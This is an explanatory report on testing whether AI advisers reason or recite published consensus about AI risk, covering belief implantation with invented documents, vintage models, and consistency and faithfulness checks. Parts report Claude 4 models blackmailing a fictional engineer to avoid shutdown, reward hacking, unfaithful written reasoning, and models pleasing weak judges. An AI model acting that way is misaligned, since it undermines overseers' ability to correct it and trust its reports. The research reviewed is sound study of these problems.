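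Claims that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Claims about the transition are probably easier to implant than claims about gravity, because no outcomes contradict them.

The bakery estimate shows that a model can reason from a recited premise. Suppose many documents claim that a general strike always defeats a coup. The general's adviser might adopt that premise, reason correctly from it, and change its advice whenever union membership changed. The adviser would pass a test of whether advice responds to the facts, but its advice would fail once machines could do the strikers' jobs.

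Because training a new model for every claim is slow, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to treat any claim in a labeled part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on claims that were not in its training. It acted on a claim without mentioning its source 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 other claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. When repeatedly challenged, it gave up claims more easily than models trained on a single claim did. However, those single-claim models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, so changing one belief can disrupt others.

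Researchers could use these methods to test whether an estimate of AI risk is an echo. Suppose a model puts the risk at 10% and has learned that AI researchers' median estimate is 5%. The researchers implant the belief that the median is 40%, and the model's own estimate rises to 24%. The share of the change that it passed on is

(24 − 10) / (40 − 5) = 0.4.

A share near 1 would suggest that the model mostly repeats the survey, while a share near 0 would suggest that the survey hardly affects its answer. A share of 0.4 is harder to interpret, because a sensible forecaster would also become more worried after learning that experts were more worried.

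An implanted belief may also fail to affect behavior that it should affect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find the flaws. Models that learn reward hacking sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers hoped that training on the documents would prevent this, but it didn't.

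### What a model falls back on

Post-training can't cover every situation, and the original training text seems to matter most in the situations post-training leaves out. In an earlier test by Anthropic, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in post-training were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the test Claude was using software tools on its own. The researchers think Claude fell back on expectations about how an AI would act that it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction.

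Researchers trained models on invented documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The models' blackmail rate then fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

Explanations worked better than examples alone. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar situations cut misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the examples also discussed the AI's ethics and values, misbehavior fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and carried over better to other situations.

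Post-training can't fully cover the minister's question either, so an adviser may fall back on published discussion, as Claude seems to have fallen back on science fiction. The success of explanations gives some hope that models can learn principles and apply them to new cases. But the researchers already knew that blackmail was wrong, and they have no comparable knowledge of whether a pause would work.

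Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the models had only memorized the constitution. Models that recalled more of it also behaved better in the blackmail test, which suggests they had learned more than the words. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. A minister who wants to know an AI adviser's values may need to ask both questions.

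Documents can also determine what a model learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents about why an AI might prefer some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences. Afterward, the first copy favored affordable art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. This result is closer to the minister's concern than the blackmail tests are, because the documents changed political opinions. Two companies could train their advisers on the same examples of careful advice and still end up with one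 cautious adviser and one bold one if their earlier training documents explained that advice differently.

Post-training can also supply a view that the pretraining text barely contains. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) examined where small models with published training data got their statements about themselves. Chatbots' stock denial of being conscious was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations used in post-training. An adviser's moderate estimate of AI risk might have a similar source. If so, deleting every published estimate from the pretraining text would change the adviser's answer little.

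### Models from 1913 and 1930

Removing a subject from modern text is difficult because the web repeats it in so many places. A vintage model avoids much of this difficulty by learning only from text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a training collection of 54 billion tokens, almost all from books in Harvard's library.

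Researchers can use vintage models to test the claim that a language model from Galileo's time would have rejected Galileo. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie, a vintage model trained on text from before 1931, is far from being able to do this. Levine and colleagues showed it a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In its best result, it took a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This is a very small step beyond its training text, which was written decades before Python existed.

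Talkie's picture of 2026 looks more like recitation. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it predicted that iron railroads would crisscross Europe and that steamships would take ten days between London and New York. Ocean liners were already crossing the Atlantic in about five days by 1930. Talkie's training text covers the century from 1831, according to *Chronologic* (2026), so it may have repeated a prediction from one of its older books.

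### Surprise and foresight

Levine and colleagues also measured how well talkie anticipated nearly 5,000 historical events, using short descriptions from a New York Times feature. They calculated how surprising each description was to the model:

surprise = −log₂(P) / B,

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole description and B is its length in bytes, roughly the number of characters. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM's average surprise rose from 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff to 1.60 for later ones, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat over the centuries.

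These results suggest that the cutoffs mostly work. But low surprise for a later event doesn't show that the model predicted it, because the description may just use familiar words. A sentence about a king opening a bridge would probably have lower surprise for talkie than one about a communications satellite, whether or not either event took place.

To measure foresight, researchers would have to compare each event with a similarly worded alternative that didn't happen. Suppose a 60-byte description of a real event has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte, which is low for talkie, and an equally long description of the opposite outcome has 1.1. The total difference is 0.1 × 60, or 6 bits, so talkie would assign the false description 2⁶, or 64, times the probability of the true one.

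Low surprise can also come from leakage, which happens when text from after the cutoff gets into the training data. An old book may have a modern preface, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. TypewriterLM answered correctly that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which probably passed the date filter because the series began in 1882. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because of a congressional journal that began in 1789. Talkie can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of World War II, even though its developers used software to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases.

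To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues asked the models about individual events and had a modern model judge whether each answer contained correct information that wasn't in the question. One version of TypewriterLM gave such information for 20.3% of events from before its cutoff and 0.6% of later ones. The second figure may understate the leakage, because the model also fails to recall most events that its training text should have covered. If it recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 0.6/20.3, or 3%, of the later events have leaked. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event may appear in only one or two stray volumes, making it harder to recall. It could also be lower if some correct answers were lucky guesses.

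Talkie's forecasts are hard to judge because later information leaked into its training text. When asked about a second world war, it answered that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but it named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Italy invaded Yugoslavia in 1941. Naming these flashpoints may not show foresight, because people were already writing about both rivalries in 1930 and the training text included some information about the war itself.

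Post-training can also bring in modern ideas. Claude graded talkie's practice answers, and after this training an earlier version of talkie answered in lists, like a modern web page. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training TypewriterLM on answers that used only words from an old source passage and a few common words such as "the".

A vintage model's failures are weak evidence of what larger models could do. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. Poor scans probably explain some of the rest. In one experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the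 same pages. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%. *Chronologic* reports that talkie's conversational version does poorly even at filling in missing words, a task on which recent reasoning models score above 90%.

Talkie is therefore too weak to give a useful opinion on an intelligence explosion, and someone would first have to explain computers to it. Even its old training text contains opinions about machines taking over. For example, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots kill nearly everyone, appeared in English in 1923.

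### A model that has never seen a risk estimate

A more useful experiment for the minister would be to train a capable modern model without published estimates of AI risk, then ask it for its own estimate. Kauk, who found that models' estimates cluster around 10%, proposed such a test in November 2026. As of early December, no one appears to have published one. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest, but their filter removed most writing about AI, including the arguments about risk. They also tested the model's behavior, personality and general abilities, not its views on risk.

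A good version of the experiment would train several models that differ only in their training text about AI risk. All of them would learn how AI works and what it can do.

| Model | Published estimates | Arguments about AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Kept | Kept |
| No estimates | Removed | Kept |
| No estimates or arguments | Removed | Removed |
| Altered estimates | Tripled | Kept |

If the no-estimates model still answers about 10%, that number probably doesn't come from published figures. If its answers vary much more than the complete model's, the published figures had been keeping the complete model's answers similar. If the altered-estimates model gives a much higher figure than the complete model, it is copying the published figures or deferring to them. Removing the arguments as well would show how much they affect the answers, but a model that reasons could also change its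 answers when the arguments are removed.

The filter would have to catch estimates written in words, such as "one in ten" or "a coin flip", as well as those written in numbers. It would also have to remove other models' answers, which are now common on the web and in post-training examples. The researchers could check for leaks by asking the finished models what surveys of AI researchers have found.

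Researchers would also have to train each version several times, because chance differences between training runs could look like an effect of the text. Suppose results from runs of the same version have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 3 × √(2/n). With one run of each, it is 4.2 points, so a drop from 10% to 5% could easily be chance. With eight runs of each, it is 1.5 points, and the same drop would be convincing.

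The main obstacle is probably the amount of computing needed. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 chip-hours on H100s, a powerful type of AI chip. Computing needs are roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a single training run for a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 280 times as much, or 5.5 million chip-hours.

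Adding altered estimates near the end of training would take much less compute, but it can't remove what a model has already learned. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies another possible shortcut, confining certain dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that developers can switch off. If researchers could confine published risk estimates in the same way, they could question the same model with and without them. The test would work only if the estimates hadn't also affected the rest of the model.

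If a model had been trained on the evidence and arguments but no published estimates, and still answered 10%, the minister would have better reason to treat its answer as a second opinion rather than a copy of the experts'. The model could still be wrong about the risk.

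## Which tests can tell reasoning from recited consensus?

A minister's staff can question a commercial AI adviser hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time, but they can't retrain it on different text. The table lists six tests that don't require retraining, with the results to expect from an adviser that recites consensus and from one that reasons.

| Test | If the adviser recites | If the adviser reasons |
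|---|---|---|
| Change an irrelevant detail | The answer may change | The answer stays the same |
| Change a relevant fact | The answer stays the same | The answer moves in a predictable direction |
| Disguise a familiar problem | The answer gets worse | The answer is as good as before |
| Ask for several related probabilities | The numbers often conflict | The numbers fit together |
| Alter one of the adviser's written reasons | The conclusion stays the same | The conclusion changes too, or the adviser objects to the altered reason |
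| Search the training text | The whole answer turns up | Only the facts and general principles turn up |

An adviser that always recommends a pause will pass any test of whether irrelevant details change its advice. Passing is therefore little evidence of reasoning unless the adviser also responds to relevant facts.

### Familiar tasks with new rules

The method of altering a task to see whether a model can adapt comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 study that changed the rules of eleven familiar tasks. In one task, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 8 + 1 is written as 10. Adapting to this requires understanding addition, not just memorizing sums. Some models' arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

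A model may also fail because it misunderstood the new rule. To check for this, the researchers asked much easier questions under the same rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. A model that gets these right but the sums wrong has understood the rule and still can't apply it to the sums.

The altered task may make a model look worse at reasoning than it is if the task is harder in itself, or better if it is less new than the researchers hoped. Models did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, probably because 8 and 16 are more common in their training text. Models that were good at a normal task also tended to be better at the altered one. The researchers concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

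More recent small models have the same weakness. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), when the rules of a problem contradicted what the models had memorized, accuracy fell from 75% to 41% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64% to 36% for one with 3 billion.

To use this method on strategic advice, the staff need a new fact whose effect they can work out in advance. They need to know whether it makes the case for a pause stronger or weaker, but not whether a pause is right.

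### Details that should not matter

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a model relying on an irrelevant detail. A user had asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given the inputs 10 and 2. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't affect what the program does, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Gemma had relied on the range suggested by the names "max" and "min" instead of the arithmetic.

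Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 answers to each version of a question because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. They counted an edit as having an effect if it moved the rate of some behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 or less. The wide gap between the two limits makes sense because, with 30 answers per version, the standard error of the difference can be as large as √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 13 points.

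Slightly rewording a prompt can change a model's answer arbitrarily, such as by renaming a story's hero from Sarah to Anna. Staff who saw one such change in an AI adviser's answer could mistake instability for recitation, so they should try several rewordings.

Irrelevant details also affect answers about public policy. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested four models on 40 real policies whose effects economists had measured. Some questions asked whether a policy had raised something, lowered it or made no significant difference. With plain wording, the models answered 72% of these correctly. Telling them they were experienced econometricians lowered this to 53%. Adding an invented "analyst consensus" that the policy had no effect lowered it to 34%, about the same as guessing. Across all versions of the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 94% of these questions correctly,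 while the older GPT-4.1 answered 52% correctly.

A real consensus of analysts would be evidence, so an adviser could reasonably give it some weight. The staff could make the test fairer by adding that the analysts had not seen the data.

The same study also complicates the idea of recitation, because models often missed the result of one of the most widely cited experiments in behavioral economics. In that experiment, a daycare center fined parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. Models got this right only 39% of the time. A model that recited the experiment would have answered correctly, so the wrong answers probably came from the more common belief that fines discourage the behavior they punish. Across the 40 cases, accuracy had no clear relation to how often other researchers had cited the original study. All the studies were fairly well known, though, so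 the differences in fame may have been too small to matter.

### A familiar problem in disguise

*MemoReason* disguises familiar material on a large scale. It uses 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, with twelve questions about each. It replaces the names, dates and numbers with fictitious ones but keeps the logic intact, so a total still equals the sum of its parts and events stay in the same order. A model can answer from either version of the passage, but only the real version matches what it already knows.

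All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers depended on the replaced details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which means it made 78% more errors. Increasing the reasoning effort of one of OpenAI's open-weight models didn't remove the gap.

Yet only 1% to 3% of the wrong answers to those reasoning questions repeated the real-world fact, so familiarity had mostly helped the models in some way other than supplying the answer. A drop in accuracy when questions are disguised is therefore evidence that an adviser relies on familiar material, but it doesn't show that the adviser was copying.

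The staff could disguise the minister's question by describing two companies that are each developing a microbe to eat plastic waste. One is a year ahead, has imperfect safety tests, and must decide whether to pause. If the adviser recommends a pause for the microbe but not for AI, the staff can ask which difference between the cases justifies the different advice.

There may be a good reason, since AI can speed up its own development and a microbe can't. The disguise may also swap one set of recited opinions for another, because people have written a great deal about releasing new organisms. A useful disguise would keep every relevant fact, including the speed-up, and avoid subjects with a large literature.

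### Probabilities that should fit together

If an adviser takes each probability from a different text, the probabilities may contradict each other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes three checks for models' forecasts. Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. The probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1. No event should be rated more likely than something it implies, so a pause by June can't be rated more likely than a pause by December.

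Models often fail such checks. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls incoherence "the rule rather than the exception", because forecasting systems ask a model about each event separately. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work by Paleka and colleagues, who measured incoherence by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the model. Suppose an adviser gives a 40% chance that a rival will overtake the project and a 75% chance that it won't. If the adviser bet at these odds, someone could sell it both bets for a total of $1.15 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happened. Paleka and colleagues found substantial incoherence even in models that reasoned at length, and found that models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate.

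The staff could use such a check to find out whether an estimate of AI risk comes from the adviser's other beliefs. Suppose the adviser says that the risk of catastrophe is 10%. In separate conversations, it says that the chance of a pause is 20%, that the risk with a pause is 4%, and that the risk without one is 6%. The overall risk should then be

0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.6%.

The overall risk must lie between 4% and 6% whatever the probability of a pause, so the 10% was evidently not calculated from those figures.

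These checks take few resources and, as *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out, don't require anyone to know the right answers. But the result depends on how researchers get the probabilities from the model. The study measured how far the probabilities a model gave to a statement and its opposite were from adding up to 1. For one open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, this gap was 0.29 when the researchers took the probability from the model's first token and 0.12 when the model wrote the probability out.

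An adviser can recite coherent numbers without reasoning about the question. If it has learned "10%" from surveys, it only has to subtract that from 100% to pass the simplest check. *Revealed Rationality* notes that developers can train models to be more coherent, and such training might not improve the reasoning behind the numbers. A failed check doesn't show which number is wrong, and adjusting the numbers until they agree can make a good estimate worse.

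### Do the written reasons drive the answer?

Checking whether the adviser's explanation is sound is a good test only if the explanation affected the answer. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this research and reports that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Some also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Models' explanations tend to be more faithful when they need the written steps to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a model that passes on one kind of question may fail on another.

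A more direct test is to alter a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that small models had answered correctly in several steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 then gave a wrong answer 4% of the time on school mathematics, 22% on general-knowledge exam questions, and 41% on a set of hard reasoning problems. On the arithmetic problems in that set, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

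So the model's answers depended on its written steps for hard questions, but mostly not for easy ones. Whether an intelligence explosion is coming is a hard question for anyone, but a model trained on many answers to it may easily produce another. Its written reasons could then have no effect on its answer.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a similar test on 16 leading models, in which researchers removed one reasoning step at a time. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which had extra training in reasoning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. Some steps counted as unnecessary may still have affected the original answer, because a model can often reconstruct a missing step from the others.

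The staff could run this test by changing "a year behind" to "a month behind" in the adviser's half-finished answer. If the conclusion doesn't change, the rival's position probably wasn't driving it. But the adviser may have noticed that the altered line contradicts the briefing and rightly ignored it. Jia and Mu tried to separate models that corrected a planted error from models that silently passed over it. The share of recoveries that their grading model classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. The test is much more reliable at showing whether an error spread.

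A model may also answer correctly without writing out any steps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* found this in some mathematics problems and notes that such a model may have memorized the answer or worked it out internally. Testing without written steps cannot distinguish the two, so the researchers also edited the questions.

Looking inside the model doesn't yet replace these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system three tools for reading a model's internal activity and had it predict whether editing a question would change the model's behavior. The system predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from the conversation alone. A complete investigation by experiment, with 5 to 15 edited prompts, cost one or two dollars.

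Even if a written reason does drive the answer, the adviser may have recited that reason, and tampering with its steps won't reveal this.

### Searching for the source

The most direct evidence of recitation would be the text that the adviser recited. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) describes several ways to look for it. Researchers can measure how easily a model reproduces exact passages from its training text, how closely its answers resemble that text, or how many strings of words they share. They can also try to attribute each token of an answer to particular earlier text. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) describes a similar attempt to attribute alignment failures to beliefs in the training text.

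Less automated searches have already solved some puzzles, such as how a model with a 1913 training cutoff knew about Czechoslovakia and where chatbots' stock denials of consciousness came from. They worked because the researchers had the training text. Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish theirs, so a minister's staff could search only the public web and would miss private documents and the developer's post-training examples.

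A match is also weaker evidence of recitation than it seems. If a thousand essays say that a pause needs inspections, an adviser that worked this out from the facts would match them too. An adviser that repeats an essay's argument in new words, meanwhile, may match nothing. A search is most informative when it finds a specific shared detail that doesn't fit the case. For example, if the adviser recommends consulting a committee that exists only in another country, and an essay about that country makes the same recommendation, the adviser almost certainly recited it.

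### Work that people can't easily check

All these tests examine how an adviser reaches its answers. Redwood Research, which considers letting AIs make strategic decisions themselves, also wants to know whether the answers are good. It assumes that other work has ruled out AIs that behave well only because they recognize a test, and proposes several ways to test work that is hard to check.

One test is to try the AI on a field that poses similar difficulties but that people know better. String theory, for example, is highly abstract, but physicists have worked on it for decades and can judge new results. Developers could start an AI from an early stage of such a field and see how far it gets. They would have to remove the later results from its training text or use a vintage model, which is trained only on text from before a certain date. Redwood thinks this would allow the most thorough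 tests, but it expects them to reveal less about strategic decisions than about research.

Another test is to compare the AI's work with unpublished research. Redwood suggests using work from two organizations that study risks from AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). An AI that only recites consensus should fail to reproduce such work, while one that reasons well might arrive at similar ideas or improve on them. But members of both organizations have published related essays, so an AI may be able to reproduce some of the work from memory. Agreement would also show only that the AI thinks like these researchers, who may be wrong. If the AI reaches a different conclusion, someone still has to judge which conclusion is better.

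Redwood's most ambitious proposal requires access to training. A developer would train several copies of a model and vary the quality of the people or systems that judge their answers. For example, judges could have ten minutes per answer for one copy, an hour for another and a day for a third. The best available judges would then grade all three copies on harder and longer tasks.

If the copies produce good plans 50%, 65% and 80% of the time, the quality of their advice depends heavily on how well the judges can check it, and it will probably get worse on questions that no one can check. If the figures are 78%, 79% and 80%, there is more hope that good judgment carries over to those questions. A developer could also choose a training method using only the weak judges' grades, then see how much of the apparent improvement the better judges confirm. The rest would measure how far the method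 had taught the model to please weak judges.

The method needs some judges who are clearly better than others. Redwood concedes that in philosophy and other conceptual work, more effort may not make people's answers much more accurate. If every judge shares the same mistaken view of intelligence explosions, all three copies will learn it, and their results will look reassuring because they barely differ. Redwood's fallback is the halfway arrangement in which people keep making the strategic decisions, though this would slow the work.

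### A pause decision with four variations

The staff can combine several of these tests in a single question. For example, they could invent a briefing in which a national AI project's systems do most of its research and progress is speeding up. The minister must choose between continuing and pausing for six months to look for dangers that the safety tests miss. The nearest rival is 12 months behind, is less careful and won't pause. The minister wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, whoever causes it.

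Before testing, experts gave the newest model a 20% chance of being dangerous. It then passed the safety tests, which flag 95% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. The briefing also gives an argument for each option, and says that a famous scientist supports the pause and a less famous but equally qualified one supports continuing.

The staff write four other versions, each with one change, and ask every version 30 times. The table shows how often two imaginary advisers recommend the pause.

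| Version | Expected effect on support for a pause | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 60% | 70% |
| The rival is 1 month behind | Falls | 20% | 67% |
| Tests flag 60% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones | Rises | 90% | 73% |
| The options appear in reverse order | None | 57% | 50% |
| The two scientists trade places | Little or none | 53% | 40% |

With a 12-month lead, the project can pause for six months and still be ahead. If the lead is only one month, the same pause would probably let a less careful rival go first, so the case for pausing is weaker. Whether a shorter lead weakens the case depends on the stated facts. If the rival had offered to pause too, a short lead could be a reason to accept.

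The less reliable tests make the case for a pause stronger. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous after it passes the good tests is

0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3%.

After it passes the poor tests, the chance is about 14%.

A simple score is the average change in the expected direction for the two relevant facts, minus the average change in either direction for the two irrelevant details. Adviser A gets (40 + 30)/2 − (3 + 7)/2, or 30. Adviser B gets (3 + 3)/2 − (20 + 30)/2, or −22, because its answers change more in response to fame and order than to the rival and the tests.

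Thirty answers per version is too few to detect small differences. B's change of 20 points when the options are swapped could be chance, since the standard error is about 13 points. With 200 answers per version, it would be about 5 points. The score also counts random changes against the adviser, so the staff should ask the original question a second time to see how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

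If an adviser recommends a pause every time, worse test results can't make it do so more often. The staff should therefore also ask it how likely a pause is to be the better choice, and how short the lead would have to be to change its recommendation.

A further pair of versions can identify an adviser that has only learned a rule such as "unreliable tests are a reason to pause". In both versions, the model failed the safety tests. The chance that it is dangerous is about 83% if the tests are good but only about 27% if they are poor, so less reliable tests now weaken the case for a pause. An adviser that knows why reliability matters will favour a pause less when the tests are poor, rather than more as the rule implies.

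The staff can also grade the written answers. Wang, Du and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of What If* (2026) for 220 questions with no single right answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. A grading model checked whether each answer's text supported its causal links, and scored the answer against a list of requirements written for that question. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.6 out of 100. Depending on the model, 15% to 39% of the weaker answers drifted from the question's premise.

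For the version with a one-month lead, the requirements could include keeping to that lead throughout, explaining how a pause would reduce the danger, and saying what the rival would do in the meantime. The staff should write these requirements before they see any answers. If they take them from published essays, an adviser can score well by reciting those essays, and one that finds a better argument will get no credit for it. The grading model in the study also checked only whether an answer supported its own claims, not whether those claims were true.

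### An adviser that has learned the arguments

An adviser could pass all of this by having learned the published arguments well. Essays on AI strategy explain why a short lead makes a pause riskier and why passing a poor test means little. The adviser may put the minister's facts into these arguments and report the result.

Floridi and colleagues would not call this reasoning. They hold that models' answers look reasoned because models have learned to continue the patterns of reasoning in people's writing, such as an explanation after the word "because". But if reasoning means reaching an answer that changes when the relevant facts change, this adviser is reasoning, wherever it got the arguments.

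There is some evidence that models can apply what they have learned to cases they have not seen. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always replies in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. When the researchers showed the model a conversation in which its own replies were in German and asked for its name, it could work out that it was Pangolin. It struggled to identify two other chatbots, one that always gave the wrong yes-or-no answer and one that preferred words beginning with vowels. GPT-4o is an old model, and these inferences are much simpler than those needed for strategic advice.

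The distinction may not matter for much of what the minister asks. A doctor who correctly applies a textbook gives good treatment. *Reasoning or Reciting?* concludes that procedures tied to a familiar task aren't necessarily bad, as long as the system can also reason in unfamiliar situations.

It does matter when the minister treats the adviser as a second opinion. An adviser that learned its arguments from the minister's own experts may still catch a mistake in how they applied an argument, but it will probably share any mistake in the argument itself.

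The difference between reasoning and reciting also matters when an argument depends on an unstated condition. Suppose the rival is one month behind, but its only large data center has just burned down and will take eight months to rebuild. The usual argument against pausing with a short lead no longer applies, because the rival can't catch up during the rebuild. An adviser that has learned only "short lead, don't pause" will wrongly advise against pausing, while one that understands why the lead matters will notice that a pause now has almost no downside.

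Questions like this are probably the best test of the difference, but people can write them only about conditions they have thought of. The most important condition in an intelligence explosion may be one that the essays don't mention and the minister's staff haven't considered. The staff also have to keep their questions private, because once a question and its answer are on the web, the next model can recite them.
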